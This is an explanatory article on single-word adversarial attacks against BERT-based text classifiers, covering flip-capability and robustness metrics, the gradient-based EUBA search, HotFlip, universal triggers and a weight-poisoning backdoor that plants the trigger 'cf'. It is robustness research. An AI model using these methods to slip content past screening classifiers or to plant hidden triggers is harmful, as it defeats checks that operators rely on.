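# Finding and ranking the single words that flip a text classifier's decisions

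## What does it mean for one word to decide a classifier's output?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. Classifiers sort news stories by topic, mark film reviews as positive or negative, filter spam and flag hate speech. Companies also use them to screen messages between a chatbot and its users. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, an article for MIT News, describes a bank that wants to check each chatbot reply for anything resembling financial advice before the customer sees it. Anyone who relies on such a check has reason to find out which small changes in wording would change the label.

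Replacing or adding a single word can reverse the label a classifier gives to a text it had classified correctly, and some words do this in many texts. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues studied this effect most directly in *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024), using classifiers built from a language model called BERT.

### From words to label probabilities

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a language model of the same name, developed at Google. The model splits every text into entries from a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments. Each entry has an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it (768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller version). The model adds a vector that marks the entry's position in the text and another that marks which of two input texts it belongs to. BERT-base's twelve layers then mix information between positions, so the vector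 at each position comes to depend on every other word in the text.

BERT also puts a special marker in front of every text. After the last layer, the vector at that marker, written C, serves as a summary of the whole. A developer who wants a classifier with K labels adds a table of weights W with K rows, one per label. Multiplying C by each row gives one score per label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

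probabilities = softmax(C·Wᵀ)

BERT first goes through a long round of training on books and Wikipedia, in which it learns to predict hidden words. This is why BERT and its relatives are called "masked language models". The developer then trains the whole model on labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning. The model's prediction is the label with the highest probability.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 1.2 for "positive" and 0.8 for "negative". Softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, and a difference of 0.4 gives "positive" a probability of about 60%. Swapping one word replaces one embedding, and the change spreads through the model's twelve layers. If the scores become 1.0 and 1.1, the probability of "positive" falls to about 48% and the label flips. This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a swap that barely changes the meaning will barely change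 the scores.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an edited text that the classifier gets wrong although it got the original right, and although a human reader would give both the same label. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write the requirement as two conditions. For a classifier F, an original text X and an edited text X′,

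F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

where Sim is a measure of similarity between two texts and ε is the lowest similarity the researcher will accept. In practice Sim usually comes from a second neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each text into a vector; the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

The second condition rules out substitutions that change the correct label. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "the food was good". Replacing "good" with "bad" keeps the sentence grammatical, but a classifier that then answers "negative" is correct. In one of the paper's successful attacks, BERT labelled "This film offers many delights and surprises" positive, then switched to negative when "film" was changed to "movie" and "many" to "enough". Most readers would still take the altered sentence as praise, though slightly fainter.

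Researchers distinguish attacks by what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each embedding would affect the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only query the model, which means submitting a text and seeing the output. The output usually includes the label probabilities as well as the label, so the attacker can tell whether an edit that failed to flip the label still made the original label less probable.

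Xu and colleagues compared their results with three black-box attacks.

TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label drops. It then goes through the words from largest drop to smallest, skipping very common ones such as "the", and tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each. The attack stops if a synonym flips the label. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that lowers the correct label's probability the most and moves on to the next word.

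BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan, orders the words the same way but finds replacements by hiding the original word and using BERT to fill the gap. It can also insert a new word beside an existing one.

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLARE. At every position, CLARE tests replacing the word, inserting one after it, or merging it with its neighbour, again using a masked language model to propose the new word. It applies the most damaging edit first and continues until the label flips or it reaches a limit.

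The standard summary of such a contest is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of correctly classified test texts for which the attack finds an accepted adversarial version. ASRs are hard to compare across papers because teams use different acceptance rules. Xu and colleagues, for example, count a success only if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. When TextFooler attacked a BERT classifier of news topics, Jin and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5%, which works out to an ASR of about 87%. Li and colleagues report 56.1% for the same pairing, and Xu and colleagues report 65.2%. The three teams also trained separate classifiers and drew separate test samples, so the acceptance rule may not explain the whole gap, and comparisons are safest within a single paper.

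### Four datasets and a family of classifiers

Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on four collections of short English texts. The accuracies below are for their ordinary BERT-base classifier before any attack.

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG | News topic: world, sports, business, science and technology | 4 | 43 words | 93.7% |
| MR | Film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 32 words | 87.7% |
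| SST2 | Film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 20 words | 80.6% |
| HATE | Hate speech or not | 2 | 23 words | 94.5% |

The lengths are approximate. Jin and colleagues give an average of 20 words for MR reviews, and Li and colleagues give an average of 46 for AG stories. For HATE, Xu and colleagues cite *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* by Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), which used existing collections of offensive posts, including OffensEval.

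All of these texts are short, so the results may not generalize to longer ones. In a 20-word review, one word is 5% of the text. Film reviews in another dataset that Jin and colleagues attacked average 215 words, so one word is less than half a percent of a typical review.

When Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2025) write "large language models" in *Single Word Change Is All You Need*, they mostly mean models about the size of BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. A reader in 2026 will take the "LLMs" in the work's subtitle to mean the much larger systems behind chatbots. The main experiments use BERT-base and distilBERT-base, a compressed version of it, as classifiers, and supplementary results cover RoBERTa-base, a close relative. The abstract of the journal version uses a more exact term, "masked language models". The edited sentences are also checked without a chatbot. The Universal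 Sentence Encoder scores how close they are in meaning to the originals, a BERT model scores fluency, and human raters check a sample.

### Attacks that could change many words often changed one

TextFooler, BAE and CLARE can edit as many words as necessary, but Xu and colleagues found that a substantial share of the adversarial sentences these attacks produced against BERT differed from the original by only one word.

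| Attack | Dataset | ASR | Share of successes that changed one word | ASR counting only one-word changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | AG | 65.2% | 17.0% | 11.1% |
| BAE | AG | 19.3% | 35.8% | 6.9% |
| CLARE | AG | 84.4% | 38.6% | 32.6% |
| TextFooler | MR | 72.4% | 49.2% | 35.6% |
| BAE | MR | 41.3% | 66.6% | 27.5% |
| CLARE | MR | 90.0% | 66.2% | 59.6% |

The last column, the single-word attack success rate (ASR1), is the product of the two columns before it and the better guide to how exposed the classifier is. On MR, almost the same share of BAE's and CLARE's successful attacks changed only one word, about two thirds, but BAE succeeded less than half as often overall. Its one-word edits flipped about 28% of the reviews, and CLARE's flipped about 60%.

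The summary can't say anything much stronger than "a good part". According to Chandler, one of the researchers said the change was a single word "most of the time". That is true of BAE and CLARE on film reviews, but not of TextFooler, whose share there is just under half, or of any of the three attacks on news stories.

Earlier papers produced the same kind of output but reported it differently. Jin and colleagues gave the average percentage of words changed. For BERT, this was 16.7% on MR, where reviews average 20 words, and 22.0% on AG, where news stories average 43. That suggests about three changed words per review and nine per news story. An average like this can hide a large group of texts that flipped after one edit and a smaller group that needed many.

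The shares in the table probably also understate how many texts a single word could flip, because none of the three attacks searches the whole vocabulary for the smallest edit that works. Each attack stops at the first flip, so a one-word success means that the first edit worked. TextFooler starts with the word whose deletion hurts the classifier's prediction most and tries only synonyms for it. If the best synonym fails, the attack keeps it and moves on to the next word. A success there counts as a two-word change, even if the second edit alone would have been enough. CLARE looks at every position before making its first edit, which may be part of why it has the highest one-word success rate on both datasets. But it only considers words that a language model scores as likely in that position.

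Xu and colleagues also noticed that many of these adversarial examples used the same word in different positions. Adding "online" to business stories, for example, repeatedly caused the classifier to label them as technology news. (They describe inserting the word here, but their later measurements replace an existing word.) If the same few words keep turning up, neither an attacker nor someone testing the classifier before release needs to start a new search for every text. Xu had already based an attack on this idea in a 2023 MIT thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, and the later paper develops it under the name SP-Attack.

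### Support, reversal and reach

It is easy to run together three different things that people mean when they say a word "decides" the output.

One is support: which word in this text holds the current prediction up? TextFooler's deletion test is an answer to that. If F(X) stands for the probability of the correct label, the importance of a word w is

importance(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)

with an extra term for cases where the deletion itself changes the label. Suppose a classifier gives "The restaurant service was poor" a 97% probability of being negative, and 60% once "poor" is gone. Then "poor" has an importance of 0.37. The candidates are the five words of the sentence, and the result concerns this sentence only.

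A word can also decide the output in the sense that putting it into the text would overturn the classifier's decision. The candidates come from outside the text, potentially from the whole vocabulary. CLARE applies this sense when it picks, from the plausible words for a given position, the one that leaves the correct label with the lowest probability. The position where a new word lowers that probability most may not be the position of the most important original word. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing ways of choosing where to edit, and the attack worked better when the choice took account of both the new word and the word it replaced.

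The last question is which word has the greatest reach, meaning that it flips the most texts. A word can flip one review because of how that review happens to be phrased, then fail on the next thousand. "Online" is interesting because it kept flipping texts. Reach, the subject here, depends on the word, the classifier and the body of texts, so it can't be judged from one sentence. Xu and colleagues measure it as flip capability (κ), the share of correctly classified sentences that a word can flip, and derive from it a robustness score (ρ) for the whole classifier.

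A single phrase can also flip a classifier's decisions on many inputs. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) gives the example of "zoning tapping fiennes", three words that turn a review calling a film "visually imaginative" and "thoroughly delightful" from positive to negative. Researchers search for such a phrase once and then attach it unchanged to any input. The phrase is not meant to read naturally, and it usually needs several words, whereas "online" is enough by itself.

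A word can also flip many decisions because someone has tampered with the classifier. Kurita and colleagues altered the parameters of BERT so that, even after a user fine-tuned it normally, adding a meaningless string such as "cf" would make the classifier label nearly any negative review positive. In most of their tests on SST2, the planted strings flipped practically 100% of negative sentences. An untampered classifier labeled only 4.2% of the same sentences positive, including any it would have got wrong anyway, so "cf" has almost no effect without the tampering. The words that Xu and colleagues found, by contrast, flip untampered classifiers trained in the ordinary way on ordinary data.

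## How is a word's power to flip predictions measured?

The power of "Linux" and "striker" can be compared by trying both words in the same sentences and counting how many predictions each one flips. Xu and colleagues record the results in a matrix of ones and zeros, which they use to calculate both a word's flip capability (κ) and the classifier's robustness (ρ).

### The flip matrix

Take a set of labelled sentences and discard those the classifier gets wrong. Call the remaining set D⁺ and the classifier's vocabulary V. For a sentence x and a word w, let S(x, w) be all the sentences that result from replacing one word of x with w. A news story of 43 words has 43 such versions. The matrix A has one row per sentence in D⁺ and one column per word in V:

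A(i, j) = 1 if the classifier gives at least one sentence in S(xᵢ, wⱼ) a label other than yᵢ

A(i, j) = 0 otherwise

where yᵢ is the correct label of xᵢ.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels three business stories (s1, s2 and s3) and one technology story (s4), and its vocabulary has only five words.

| | Linux | software | striker | window | gently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (business) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
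| s2 (business) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s3 (business) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s4 (technology) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **κ** | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The flip capability of a word is the average of its column:

κ(wⱼ) = (1/|D⁺|) Σᵢ A(i, j)

The robustness of the classifier is the share of zeros in the whole matrix, here 14 out of 20, so ρ = 70%. (Chandler writes the measure as "p".) Xu and colleagues prove that ρ is one minus the average κ. The proof takes two lines:

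ρ = 1 − (1/(|D⁺|·|V|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ A(i, j)

 = 1 − (1/|V|) Σⱼ κ(wⱼ)

The first line subtracts the share of ones from 1, and the second adds up the ones column by column. In the example, the average κ is (75 + 50 + 25 + 0 + 0)/5 = 30%, which again gives a ρ of 70%. An implementation should follow the theorem, because the pseudocode in the preprint by Xu and colleagues leaves out the division by |V| and would give a robustness of −50% for the matrix above.

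Adding up the ones row by row gives the same total, so 1 − ρ is also the share of the vocabulary that can flip an average sentence. For BERT, the exact ρ is 90.9% on AG and 83.8% on MR. The researchers tested about 20,000 words, having dropped punctuation and word fragments from the vocabulary, so on average some 1,800 words could flip a news story and some 3,200 could flip a film review.

### What ρ adds to the attack success rate

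If nobody checks the quality of the edited sentences, the highest possible single-word ASR is the share of rows that contain at least one 1. All four rows above do, so it is 100%. If "software" no longer flipped s1 or s2, the ASR would stay at 100%, because "Linux" still flips both, but ρ would rise to 16/20, or 80%. With a realistic vocabulary, one sentence may flip for a single word and another for thousands, but both count equally toward the ASR.

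Xu and colleagues report a real case in which ρ changed but the ASR barely did. They ran their single-word attack, SP-Attack, on a distilBERT classifier of film reviews before and after retraining it on edited sentences. The ASR was 73.2% before and 73.4% after, while ρ on the test reviews rose from 72.7% to 79.6%, so the share of sentence-word pairs that flip fell by about a quarter. These values of ρ are estimates that can only be too high, and the error may differ between the two classifiers. For BERT on MR, the estimate was 2.6 points above the exact value, so a 6.9-point rise is probably not just estimation error.

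A classifier can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. When the researchers retrained the same distilBERT classifier on random word substitutions instead, ρ rose to 78.1%, which is better, but the ASR rose to 92.2%, which is much worse.

One likely reason is that ρ gives every word equal weight, whereas SP-Attack uses only the 50 words with the highest estimated κ. If retraining lowered the κ of all 50 words from 50% to zero and changed nothing else, ρ would rise by about an eighth of a percentage point in a vocabulary of 20,000 words. The ASR also counts only edits that pass the similarity check, which ρ does not include. Xu and colleagues argue that ρ measures robustness to single-word changes more effectively than the ASR. That seems right for a typical word, but the ASR is a better guide to what a well-informed attacker could do.

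Another advantage of ρ is that its exact value doesn't depend on how well an attack searches. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from ASRs rest on comparisons of unlike things. Their running example is jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get around a chatbot's safety rules, but the problem also affects attacks on text classifiers. With an exhaustive matrix, the attack's search method no longer affects the comparison, but the choice of word list does. Deleting "window" and "gently" from the toy vocabulary would lower ρ from 70% to 50% without any change to the classifier.

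### What a 1 in the matrix leaves out

A 1 in the matrix means only that some version of the sentence changed label. The matrix doesn't measure fluency or meaning, which Xu and colleagues check later, when they build attacks. If replacing "profits" with "Linux" in "Quarterly profits fell" changes the label, the flip counts towards κ even though the new sentence is gibberish. A flip caused by swapping "good" for "bad" also counts, even though the swap changes the meaning.

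The matrix also does not record in how many positions a word flips the label. A word gets full credit for a 43-word story if it flips the label in just one position, even though putting it in a random position would succeed only about 2% of the time. Because one position is enough, longer texts have more chances to flip, which partly offsets the smaller weight of each word in them.

The effect of inserted text can depend on its position. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) trained a legal version of BERT to recognize unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. They then inserted fixed phrases of three to eight words or word pieces to make unfair clauses look fair to the model. The phrases were more effective at the beginning of a clause than in the middle or at the end.

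A single κ for all labels would also hide the direction of the flip. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), which introduced "zoning tapping fiennes", also tested single words on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less for all three classifiers tested. One classifier then labeled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. On true contradiction pairs, the five most damaging words found lowered accuracy by an average of only 8 to 19 points, depending on the classifier.

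It can also give a misleading ranking when one label is much more common than the others. In the terms-of-service data, fair clauses outnumber unfair ones nine to one. Imagine a word that makes the classifier accept every unfair clause as fair but never flips a fair one. It would be ideal for a company with something to hide, yet its κ would be only about 10%. A word that flips a fifth of the fair clauses to "unfair" would score about 18% and rank higher. The remedy is to calculate κ separately for each correct label y. The overall score is then a weighted average:

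κ(w) = Σ_y (share of D⁺ with label y) × κ_y(w)

Xu and colleagues' algorithm for estimating κ already counts each word's flips separately for each correct label before adding them up, so the separate scores would take almost no extra computation. It doesn't record which label the classifier switched to, though this would be worth knowing for a dataset like AG, which has four labels.

### Why the same word gets different scores

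A κ score applies only to one classifier, one task and one set of sentences. Xu and colleagues list having to recompute it for each new dataset and classifier as a limitation of their method. For example, "Linux" pushes news stories towards the technology label, which doesn't exist when the task is classifying film reviews.

The same word can also rank differently for two classifiers trained for the same task. Wallace and colleagues tested classifiers by putting the same five words, one at a time, in front of the same neutral SNLI sentences. "Nothing" was the second most damaging word for the ESIM model, reducing its accuracy to 1.7%, but the least damaging for the Decomposable Attention model, whose accuracy fell to 23.6%.

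ρ also depends on which sentences are tested. For BERT on MR, Xu and colleagues estimate ρ at 86.4% on training reviews and 77.2% on test reviews, so flips were about 1.7 times as common on the test reviews. On SST2, the difference was small and in the other direction. The classifier's accuracy matters too, because D⁺ contains only the sentences it gets right. A weak classifier may get many borderline sentences wrong, and excluding them can make ρ misleadingly high.

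The ranking also depends on the kind of edit. Prepending a word inserts it at a fixed position, so it can never flip more sentences than inserting the same word at the best position. Replacement is harder to compare with either, because it also removes a word, and the removal may cause the flip.

A very simple classifier shows the difference. It adds up a weight for each word, adds 0.5, and labels a film review positive if the total is above zero. "Charming", "funny" and "warm" have a weight of 2, "slow" has −1 and "unwatchable" has −6. All other words have zero. The classifier labels these four reviews correctly:

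- "The middle part is slow" (total −0.5, negative)
- "A charming and funny film" (4.5, positive)
- "A warm, funny story" (4.5, positive)
- "Warm, funny and charming" (6.5, positive)

| Word | Weight | Share flipped by replacement (κ) | Share flipped by insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| unwatchable | −6 | 75% | 50% |
| table | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| slow | −1 | 0% | 0% |

Replacing "slow" with "table" flips the first review by bringing the total to 0.5. Any other word with a weight of zero would do the same, and none of them would flip a review by insertion. "Unwatchable" also has a larger effect as a replacement. Replacing "warm" with it in the last review lowers the total to −1.5, but inserting it leaves all the praise in place and the total at 0.5.

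Part of a word's κ can come from how fragile the sentences are rather than from the word itself. This may help explain why, in the brute-force measurements, 95% of words could each flip at least 6.5% of the AG stories.

### Scores for the words already in a text

Many tools for explaining classifiers also rank words, but they rank the words of a given text by how much each contributes to the prediction. These are called attribution methods. The deletion test in TextFooler is one of the simplest. Three others are common:

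- Gradient times input multiplies a word's embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding. The result is a linear estimate of how much the output would change if the embedding shrank to zero.
- LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. A word's score is its coefficient in that model.
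- Shapley values come from game theory. Imagine adding the words of the text one at a time and noting how much the output changes when a given word joins. The word's score is the average of that change over every possible order.

Any of these methods, applied to the total for "The middle part is slow", gives "slow" a score of −1 and every other word zero. That is a good explanation, since the review would be classified as positive without "slow". But "slow" has a κ of 0%, lower than "table". It can't flip the one negative review, because it pushes towards "negative", and it is too weak to flip any of the positive ones. "Unwatchable" doesn't appear in any of the reviews, so it has no attribution score, but it has the highest κ of the three words.

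Changing a feature with a high attribution score doesn't guarantee a flip. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) distinguish necessity from sufficiency. A feature is necessary if changing it would change the output, and sufficient if keeping it fixed would preserve the output however the other features changed. They ranked features by LIME or Shapley values on two datasets about income and credit, and found more ways to flip the output by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. The datasets were tables of personal and financial details, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text.

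*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) ran a similar test on text, with language models as the classifiers. It used an attribution method to choose which words to change, and measured how much of the text a second model had to rewrite to flip the label. Simple methods, including deletion, generally needed the fewest changes. On AG news stories, however, no method consistently did better than choosing words at random. Even a good choice of where to edit would not determine which new word to put there, and κ scores the new word.

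In that paper, "flip rate" means the share of labels the second model flipped. But in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), it means the share of texts in which a small edit makes a different word the most important one, whether or not the label changes.

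## How can that power be estimated without trying every word in every position?

### The cost of trying everything

Filling in one row of the flip matrix exactly requires running the classifier with every vocabulary word in every position of the sentence. For a 43-word news story and a vocabulary of 30,000 entries, that takes 43 × 30,000 = 1.29 million runs. Even the shortened list of about 20,000 words needs 860,000 runs. A researcher can stop testing a word once it flips the label, but this saves less than a tenth of the work, because about 90% of sentence-word pairs on AG never flip.

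Xu and colleagues did the exhaustive count for two BERT classifiers on a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor. It took 197 hours for AG (720 seconds per sentence) and 115 hours for MR (415 seconds per sentence). These figures imply a little under 1,000 sentences for each dataset. At 720 seconds each, all 120,000 training stories in AG would take about 24,000 hours, or more than two and a half years.

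The result would also apply to only one classifier. Xu and colleagues report ρ for 48 classifiers, covering three base models on four datasets, each in its ordinary form and after three kinds of retraining. For all but the two BERT classifiers, they estimated ρ with a method they call the efficient upper bound algorithm (EUBA).

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

EUBA builds on a shortcut from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a classifier that reads AG news stories letter by letter. In a story about the 100th birthday of the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from "world", with 57% probability, to "science and technology", with 95%. Finding that change by trial and error would take one run of the classifier for every letter of the alphabet in every position.

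HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one slot per letter of the alphabet. The slot for the letter in use holds a 1 and every other slot holds a 0. Replacing letter a with letter b therefore subtracts 1 from a's slot and adds 1 to b's. If J is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, then the first-order approximation is

change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

Each term is the rate at which the loss J rises as the number in that slot rises. For a classifier, J is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, so J rises as that probability falls. If the derivative is 0.1 for a and 0.4 for b, replacing a with b should raise J by about 0.3, which multiplies the probability by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74.

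One forward pass through the model computes the loss, and one backward pass, from the output back to the input, gives the derivative for every slot in every position. These two passes are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap, by subtracting the current word's derivative from the new word's derivative at the same position.

The same calculation works for words, with one slot per word of the vocabulary. A model that reads words turns a one-hot vector into an embedding by looking up a row in a table, so the derivative for word b is the dot product of b's embedding with the gradient at that position. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) Writing g for that gradient and e for an embedding,

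change in J ≈ g · (e_b − e_a)

In BERT-base, this takes 768 multiplications per swap. Running the model on a news story takes billions.

The estimate only describes the text as it stands. To change several letters, Ebrahimi and colleagues had to compute new gradients after each change. They kept the ten most promising versions of the text at every step, a procedure called beam search, and allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters. This made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. An attacker who changed letters at random, without gradients, did much worse, so the gradients were clearly picking out damaging edits. (A version for words, under strict rules meant to preserve meaning, succeeded on only 2% of correctly classified film reviews.)

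Insertion is harder to estimate than replacement. Adding a letter shifts every later letter in the word by one place, so HotFlip has to treat it as a series of swaps. κ is based on replacing a word, which is convenient for this method because it changes only one embedding.

An attack needs just one effective edit per text, so the estimate only has to put a good candidate near the top. But measuring κ means finding every word that can flip the sentence, including words whose estimated effect is unremarkable. Averaging the gradients over many texts, as Wallace and colleagues did in their search for universal triggers, isn't enough either, because κ depends on which individual sentences flip.

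### Masking each position in turn

EUBA computes its gradients with the original word hidden. It replaces the word with BERT's mask, a special vocabulary entry that stood for hidden words during the model's early training. For "Quarterly profits fell", the algorithm makes three versions of the sentence, each with a different word masked, and runs the classifier forward and backward on each.

Let p_k be the probability of the correct label when position k is masked, and let g_k be the gradient of log p_k with respect to the mask's embedding. The score for putting word w in position k is

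u(w, k) = g_k · (e_w − e_mask) + log p_k

This approximates the correct label's log probability once w is in place, so a low u marks a promising candidate. The algorithm needs only one pair of passes per position and can then score the whole vocabulary with dot products.

Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 768. With some position masked, the correct label has a probability of 0.9, the gradient is (2, −1) and the mask's embedding is (0, 0). For a word whose embedding is (−1, 0.5),

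u = 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 0.5 + log 0.9 = −2.5 − 0.105 ≈ −2.6

Converting back from the logarithm gives a probability of about 0.07, so this word looks very likely to flip the label. For a word at (0.2, 0.1),

u = 2 × 0.2 + (−1) × 0.1 + log 0.9 = 0.3 − 0.105 ≈ 0.2

This corresponds to an impossible probability of 1.2. The true logarithm levels off as the probability approaches 1, but a straight line keeps rising. So u can help rank candidates, but it can't replace running the classifier.

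With more than two labels, even an accurate u would not always show whether a word flips the decision. On AG, which has four labels, the classifier always predicts the correct label if that label's probability is above 50% and never if it is below 25%. In between, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other three labels, which u does not measure.

### Two phases of checking

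In phase 1, EUBA sorts all the possible replacements for a sentence by u and runs the classifier on them from lowest to highest. When a word flips the label, EUBA records the success and skips that word's other positions, since further successes with the same word wouldn't raise κ. Phase 1 ends after m failures in a row. Xu and colleagues normally set m to 512.

Phase 2 uses results from earlier sentences. For each correct label, EUBA counts how many sentences each word has flipped. It sorts the words by their count for the current sentence's label and tries those that haven't yet flipped the sentence, each in the position where its u is lowest. It again stops after m failures in a row. The counts have to be separate for each label because a word that changes the classifier's decision from business to technology is unlikely to flip a story about technology.

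Here is how this might go for the business story "Quarterly profits fell", with m set to 2 to keep the example short.

| Phase | Replacement | Result | Failures in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | profits → Linux | flip | 0 |
| 1 | fell → Linux | skipped, since "Linux" has already succeeded | 0 |
| 1 | profits → software | no flip | 1 |
| 1 | Quarterly → software | flip | 0 |
| 1 | profits → striker | no flip | 1 |
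| 1 | fell → window | no flip | 2, end of phase 1 |
| 2 | fell → browser | flip | 0 |
| 2 | profits → striker | no flip | 1 |
| 2 | fell → window | no flip | 2, end of phase 2 |

Phase 1 doesn't reach "browser" because the word is too far down its list. Phase 2 tries it because it flipped many earlier business stories, and the sentence's row in the matrix ends up with three 1s instead of two.

The classifier also runs twice on the replacements with "striker" and "window", and the repeated failures end phase 2. The published pseudocode allows this. An implementation that recorded failed edits and did not count them again would get further down the list with the same m, and would always find at least as many flips in that sentence.

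The order of the sentences matters too. When the algorithm reaches the first business story, the tallies for that label contain nothing from other stories, so phase 2 has little data to use until more stories have been processed. Phase 2 also gives the most extra chances to words that have already done well, so EUBA probably estimates κ more accurately for words at the top of the ranking than for those in the middle. That suits an attack that uses only the top 50 words, but it could exaggerate the gap between those words and the rest.

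### Why the errors go in one direction

EUBA never records a flip on the strength of u alone. Every 1 in its matrix comes from a run in which the classifier actually gave a wrong label. Its mistakes are all flips that it missed, which it leaves as 0. If Â is the estimated matrix and A the exact one, then Â(i, j) ≤ A(i, j) for every sentence and word. Averaging down a column gives

estimated κ(w) ≤ exact κ(w)

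for every word. Since ρ is one minus the average κ, it follows that

estimated ρ ≥ exact ρ

With no limit on m, EUBA would eventually check every candidate and both estimates would become exact.

The guarantee covers only the sentences in the sample, so an estimate can be higher than the word's κ on the full dataset. Xu and colleagues measured ρ on 1,000 training sentences, and a word that flips 49% of such a sample could easily flip 46% or 52% of the whole dataset.

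The bounds also don't guarantee the right order. If one word has an estimated κ of 30% and another 28%, the search may have missed more of the second word's flips.

### What EUBA costs

EUBA is cheapest when the classifier is perfectly robust. Every check then fails and each phase ends after exactly m runs. For a sentence of L words, the cost is

L × (one forward pass + one backward pass) + 2m × (one forward pass)

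With 43 words and m = 512, this takes 43 pairs of passes followed by 1,024 checks, while an exhaustive search over 20,000 words takes 860,000 runs.

Real classifiers need more queries, because each success resets the count of failures. Xu and colleagues report that EUBA used an average of 12,242 queries per sentence to estimate κ on film reviews. An exhaustive search of a 32-word review would need about 640,000, roughly 50 times as many.

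Any method that confirms each flip by running the classifier needs at least one run per flip, which limits how much further the number of runs could fall. On average, about 3,200 words can flip one of these reviews, and EUBA's estimate of ρ for BERT on MR implies that it found about 2,700 of them. If the figure of 12,242 queries comes from the same classifier and reviews, more than one check in five found a flip, so a better ranking could cut the number of checks by a factor of four or five at most without losing flips. A more vulnerable classifier takes longer to measure because it has more flips to confirm.

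### Two simpler versions

Xu and colleagues compared EUBA with two alternatives, setting m to 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 and plotting the estimated ρ against the time spent on each sentence. Every estimate is an upper bound, so the lowest is the closest to the true value. For the same amount of time, the full version of EUBA gave the lowest estimates on both AG and MR.

One alternative limited phase 1 to a single position per word, the one with the lowest u. This cuts the number of candidates for a 32-word review from 640,000 to 20,000, but it misses a flip whenever the word works only in another position.

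The other alternative left out the mask and computed the gradient from the original sentence, as HotFlip does. For a word w replacing the word x_k, the score becomes

v(w, k) = g · (e_w − e_{x_k}) + log p

where p is the probability of the correct label for the unedited sentence and g is the gradient at position k. This is cheaper, because one forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all positions at once. But the saving is small next to the cost of checking. A 43-word story needs only 43 pairs of passes with the mask, and then at least 1,024 checks either way when m is 512. With m at 2,048, the version without the mask took so long that the researchers left it off their chart. One possible reason is that a poorer ranking scatters the successes along the list, so they keep resetting the count and delaying the end of the phase.

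The version without the mask makes more sense when speed matters more than a complete count. Xu and colleagues use it to create training examples, where they need just one promising replacement per sentence but have a very large number of sentences to process.

### How close the estimates come

Exact values exist only for BERT on AG and MR.

| Dataset | Estimated ρ | Exact ρ | Share of pairs that flip, estimated | Share of pairs that flip, exact | Share of flips missed |
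|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG | 91.5% | 90.9% | 8.5% | 9.1% | about 7% |
| MR | 86.4% | 83.8% | 13.6% | 16.2% | about 16% |

Xu and colleagues describe EUBA's estimates as very close to the true ρ. That is fair for AG, but for MR, EUBA missed about one flip in six. The resulting gap of 2.6 points looks small because ρ itself is more than 80%.

These shares assume that both measurements used the same sentences and words. The sentences probably match, because the exhaustive search covered about 985 sentences on AG and 998 on MR, which is what would remain of a 1,000-sentence training sample after removing the few that the classifier got wrong. If the samples were different, chance could explain some of the gap, and perhaps all of it on AG.

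The exhaustive search presumably also used the 20,000-word list, since that list is part of the general procedure for measuring ρ, but Xu and colleagues don't say so explicitly. If the search used all 30,000 entries instead, some of the gap would come from the extra punctuation marks and word fragments.

The comparison is also between averages over the whole vocabulary. Xu and colleagues don't report how far the estimated κ of individual words falls below the exact value, or how many of the true top 50 words EUBA identifies. The error for a particular word could be much larger than the average gap of 0.6 points.

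### Which flips a linear estimate misses

One source of error is the use of log-probabilities, and it would remain even if the classifier's scores responded to embeddings in a perfectly straight line. With two labels, let d be the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one. The correct label wins when d is above zero. By the rules of calculus,

gradient of log p = (1 − p) × gradient of d

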